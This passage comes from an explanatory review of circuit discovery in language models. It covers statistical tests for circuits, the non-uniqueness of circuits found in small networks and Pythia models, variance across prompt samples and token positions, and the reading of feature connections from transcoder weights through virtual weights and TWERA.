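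For the last step, Claudia Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. According to Geng and colleagues, the tests check whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. A simple test of this kind compares the circuit with N random ones. If r of them score at least as high as the circuit, the p-value for the claim that the circuit is better than a random one is (r + 1)/(N + 1). For example, if none of 99 random circuits scores as high, the p-value is 0.01.

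Showing that the circuit preserves the behaviour needs a different test, because with few prompts even a poor circuit may not differ significantly from the model. The researcher should fix a tolerance in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and test whether the difference is smaller. To test minimality, the researcher can add random edges to the circuit and check whether removing an original edge does more damage than removing an added one. With 963 edges and a 5 per cent significance level, about 48 would pass even if all were useless, so this test needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

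## Whether a circuit is unique and holds on other inputs

More than one circuit for the same behavior can pass every test in the previous section. A circuit that passes can also fail on prompts unlike the ones researchers used to find it. Uniqueness is easiest to study in networks so small that a computer can list every candidate circuit.

### Counting explanations in tiny networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. They searched for explanations of the network in two ways.

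Starting from the circuit, they ran every possible subgraph as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.25 as "true", and AND if we count only activations above 0.75. A reading is valid only if the gates fit together all the way to the output. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

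Starting from the algorithm, they used the swapping test of causal abstraction. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same outputs through different intermediate steps. They searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values of two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms passed the test perfectly, with 159 different assignments to neurons in total.

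The counts grew quickly with the size of the network. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to four gates, so training on more tasks may reduce the number of possible explanations.

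These numbers probably overstate the problem. Running a subgraph alone amounts to setting everything else to zero, the replacement that often favoured damaged circuits in InterpBench. The test also doesn't require completeness, so a circuit passes even if the rest of the network could do the task without it. Some of the explanations could also be true together, because a network with spare neurons can compute OR in one neuron and "A without B" in another. This doesn't apply when two explanations assign different gates to the same neuron.

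To see whether the problem persists in a larger network, Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers, only three neurons wide, contained 3,209 valid circuits. A valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any. But the team made those layers narrow by design, so the result doesn't show how many circuits wide layers would have.

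Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do or helps someone control it. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different things and make the same predictions. This view is convincing as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions about whatever a researcher wants to do next, but they may not. For example, if either of two routes can produce an answer, a circuit with one route predicts the output as well as a circuit with the other, but the behaviour will continue if someone tries to stop it by removing only the first route.

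### Different edges, similar answers

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models. The task was to copy from a list of random words. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should output D. They divided the words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each model and condition, they ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts.

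The table gives the results for the four larger models and omits the smallest, which has 70 million parameters and often failed at the task. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number in at least one of them. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right word.

| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
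|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5 per cent of their edges, almost as few as two circuits from different bands. Yet the circuits did nearly as well on other conditions as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialisation" for circuits that look adapted to their inputs but do much the same thing. They suggest that the model has several workable routes, and that small differences between samples determine which one the search keeps.

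The edges that ACDC chose in all five conditions gave lower accuracy than a full circuit. Adding those it chose in three or four conditions closed at least 99 per cent of that gap in every model but the smallest. Edges found in only one condition were mostly noise, since only about 1 per cent of them appeared in all three samples.

The team also reports that band-specific edges help other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as their own. But in all five models, the gain on a circuit's own band equals the whole difference between the universal core and the full circuit. The test therefore appears to have added every edge outside the core, including many that several bands share, which makes the figure less informative about edges specific to one band.

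The circuits are also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on more common words, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger number of edges in the circuits for rare words. Tracing this model only on common words would still produce a circuit that fails on more than a quarter of the prompts with rare ones.

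An average can hide such a gap. For the 160-million-parameter model, the team also extracted a circuit from prompts without the filler words between the two copies of the list. When tested both ways, the short-prompt and standard circuits retained 96.7 per cent of their accuracy on average. But on the standard prompts, the short-prompt circuit reached 80.4 per cent, compared with 92.4 per cent for the standard circuit.

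To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. A circuit that was right 99.9 per cent of the time on its own rule was right 57.7 per cent of the time on the other, close to the 50 per cent expected from choosing randomly between the two rules' answers. The method can therefore find separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, though it might miss a subtler difference in an ordinary language model.

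A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Circuits found on words in one frequency band worked well on words in other bands. Only one of five models showed a statistically reliable advantage for circuits tested on their own band, and that advantage was 1.9 percentage points.

### Edges, components and repeated runs

How similar two circuits look also depends on whether a researcher compares their edges or their components. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions in two ways. The edge-level test keeps only those edges intact, while the source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of the components where those edges start. In the largest model, accuracy was about 0.12 in the edge-level test and 0.97 in the source-level test. The source-level score shows that the right components are present, but most of that accuracy comes from connections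 outside the circuit.

Studies disagree about how stable circuits are. Seth and colleagues describe EAP, EAP-IG and a related method as producing "highly stable circuits across data resamples", but *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds substantial variation in EAP-IG circuits and distinguishes three kinds. The disagreement may arise because Seth and colleagues' toolkit stores scores for components or neurons, and a list of important components can stay the same while the edges between them change.

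| What changes | What varies |
|---|---|
| A new sample of the same kind of prompt | The circuit |
| The wording of the prompts | The circuit |
| The individual prompt on which a fixed circuit runs | The circuit's faithfulness |

The paper proposes CEAP, a method that reduces the variation between samples. The paper considers the variation between individual prompts mostly harmless, because extremely poor scores often result from how the metric is defined. Dividing by a logit difference close to zero, as in the previous section, can produce such scores. The variation with wording is harder to remove, since prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. Because people can phrase a task in countless ways, the paper argues that it may be hard to find one circuit that explains and controls the whole task.

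The simplest safeguard is to repeat the search on separate samples and keep the edges that appear in most runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more. This takes a lot of computation with ACDC. Their 75 circuits for the copying task took about 736 hours of GPU time. To claim that a model uses different mechanisms for two kinds of input, a researcher should also run each circuit on the other kind, because two runs on the same kind would also produce circuits with low overlap.

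### What averaging over prompts hides

The scores behind most circuits are averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) writes the quantity that researchers are trying to estimate for an edge e as

μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)]

where S is the edge's score on a prompt x with counterfactual x′, and E is the average over all prompts of the relevant kind. The paper notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain their estimate of this average is.

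Suppose an edge belongs to a mechanism that the model rarely uses. It scores 3 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest, so its true average is 0.3, the same as for an edge that scores 0.3 on every prompt. With a threshold of 0.25, the first edge stays in the circuit only if at least nine of 100 sampled prompts use it. About a third of random samples of that size contain fewer, so the edge is dropped. With 1,000 prompts, the chance of dropping it falls to about 4 per cent. If the threshold were 0.35, a larger sample would make dropping the edge more likely, because its true average is below the threshold.

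More data therefore makes the average more precise but can't reveal a mechanism that averaging hides. A researcher can find such a mechanism by looking at how scores vary between prompts. In this example, a plot of the first edge's scores would show two separate groups, and the researcher could trace a circuit for each.

Pooling can also combine mechanisms that the model never uses together. If half the prompts use one route and half use another, both may score highly enough to enter the circuit, and the diagram then shows both routes as if every answer depended on them. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced the indirect-object task one prompt at a time in three models and found that the circuits fell into families associated with different templates. The same name-mover head could carry different signals in different templates, so a list of heads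 wouldn't have shown the difference.

### Keeping token positions apart

Most circuit-discovery methods also pool over token positions. ACDC, as Bayat Makou and colleagues used it, either keeps an edge at every position or drops it at every position. Suppose an edge between two heads contributes +2 to the right answer at the subject of a sentence and −2 at the verb. A method that adds up the signed scores gets zero and drops the edge. Even if the edge is kept, the circuit doesn't show at which positions it matters.

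A position-aware method scores an edge separately at the subject and at the verb, and can keep it at one position without keeping it at the other. This requires positions to correspond across prompts, which is guaranteed in templates where every name is one token long, like those for the indirect-object task. In ordinary text, the fifth token might be a subject in one sentence and a preposition in the next, so someone has to label the corresponding parts, such as "subject" and "verb", and then average the scores within each part. Treating positions separately also creates more candidate edges, so there are more scores to compute, and estimating them reliably takes more prompts.

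Pooling over positions could make circuits appear to transfer better than they do. If rare words need an edge at one position and common words need the same edge at another, a circuit that keeps the edge everywhere will work for both. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked how attribution for shared edges was distributed over the five positions that differed between their original and counterfactual prompts. The distributions differed slightly more between word bands than between samples from the same band. The differences were tiny but not due to chance. The team concedes that this check doesn't replace a position-aware search.

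### Reading connections for all inputs from the weights

Instead of combining circuits from many prompts, a researcher could try to read the connections from the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt. Transcoders make this possible in principle. For two features of a cross-layer transcoder at the same token position, Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight from a source s to a target t as

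Vₛₜ = (Σₗ dₛˡ) · eₜ

where dₛˡ is the vector that s adds to the MLP output of layer l, eₜ is the encoder vector of t, and the sum runs from the layer of s to the last layer before t. Multiplying Vₛₜ by the activation of s gives the part of the edge that travels straight along the residual stream. The weight leaves out everything that attention heads carry between positions, because that part depends on the attention patterns of each prompt.

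The main problem is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular and almost every pair has some virtual weight. If two features are never active together, even a large positive weight between them has no effect, but a negative weight may keep the target inactive. For one feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to features with no obvious relation to games.

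To filter out such weights, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each one by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERAₛₜ = (E[aₜ aₛ] / E[aₜ]) · Vₛₜ

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target, and E is the average over many tokens of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation on it. The following made-up example has four tokens and two sources.

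| Token | Target | Source 1 (virtual weight 0.5) | Source 2 (virtual weight 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

For source 1, the weighted average is (1 × 5 + 3 × 1) / (1 + 3) = 2, so its TWERA is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Source 2 is never active together with the target, so its weighted average and TWERA are both zero, although its virtual weight is ten times as large as source 1's.

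When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. Connections to a similar game feature and to one for Ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated ones disappeared. But the correction can also make a negligible weight look important. A virtual weight of 0.05 gets a TWERA of 2 if the source's weighted average is 40, which is twice the score of source 1. The ranking then mostly reflects which features occur together, which can happen without one affecting the other.

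### Why the correction hides inhibition

Suppose a source has a virtual weight of −4 and an activation of 2, so it adds −8 to the target. If the target's other inputs add up to 3, its pre-activation is −5 and it stays inactive. The product aₜaₛ is therefore zero on this token. If the source keeps the target inactive whenever the source is active, the product is zero on all tokens and the TWERA is zero, as it would be for two unrelated features.

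If the other inputs add up to 10 instead, the target still has an activation of 2. The connection now gets a negative TWERA, but the token has a weight of only 2, rather than the 10 it would have had without the inhibition. The more effectively one feature suppresses another, the less of the suppression appears in the score. An attribution graph for a single prompt has the same limitation, because suppressed features are inactive and therefore missing from the graph. Collecting more text doesn't solve the problem, because the inhibition itself keeps the two features from being active together.

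### Addition as a favourable case

Restricting the set of features is another way to reduce interference. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them, which left 2,931 in their 18-layer model. They looked at the uncorrected virtual weights between these features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same kind of restriction gave a graph in which most connections made sense, given the sums each feature responds to. These connections showed the same steps as the earlier graph for 36 + 59, but for sums in general.

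This filter avoids the problem with TWERA because it considers each feature separately. It can keep a strong negative weight between two features that are never active together, as long as each is active on some of the sums. But addition is unusually convenient because researchers can list every input. Outside such a narrow domain, they would again have to choose a sample of prompts that represents the behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had some success elsewhere, finding for example that features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for specific kinds of harm. But they found most connections across all inputs hard to understand.

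### One word, many features

Even an easily interpreted connection between two features may cover only some of the cases a researcher has in mind. Because of feature splitting, Claude 3.5 Haiku has several "say during" features, and none was active on all twelve prompts that the model completes with "during". A virtual weight into one of these features doesn't describe how the model behaves on prompts where only the others are active.

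This makes it hard to tell whether a circuit carries over from one prompt to another. Two graphs might have no "say during" feature in common even though the model does the same thing on both prompts, so counting shared features would wrongly suggest that the circuits differ. Researchers also can't test this by suppressing the first graph's features on the second prompt, because suppressing features that are already inactive there has no effect. They have to find the features with the same role again on each prompt, and if they group them by hand, they may see a match that isn't there. Smaller transcoders have more general features, which are easier to follow between prompts, but they capture less of what the model computes.
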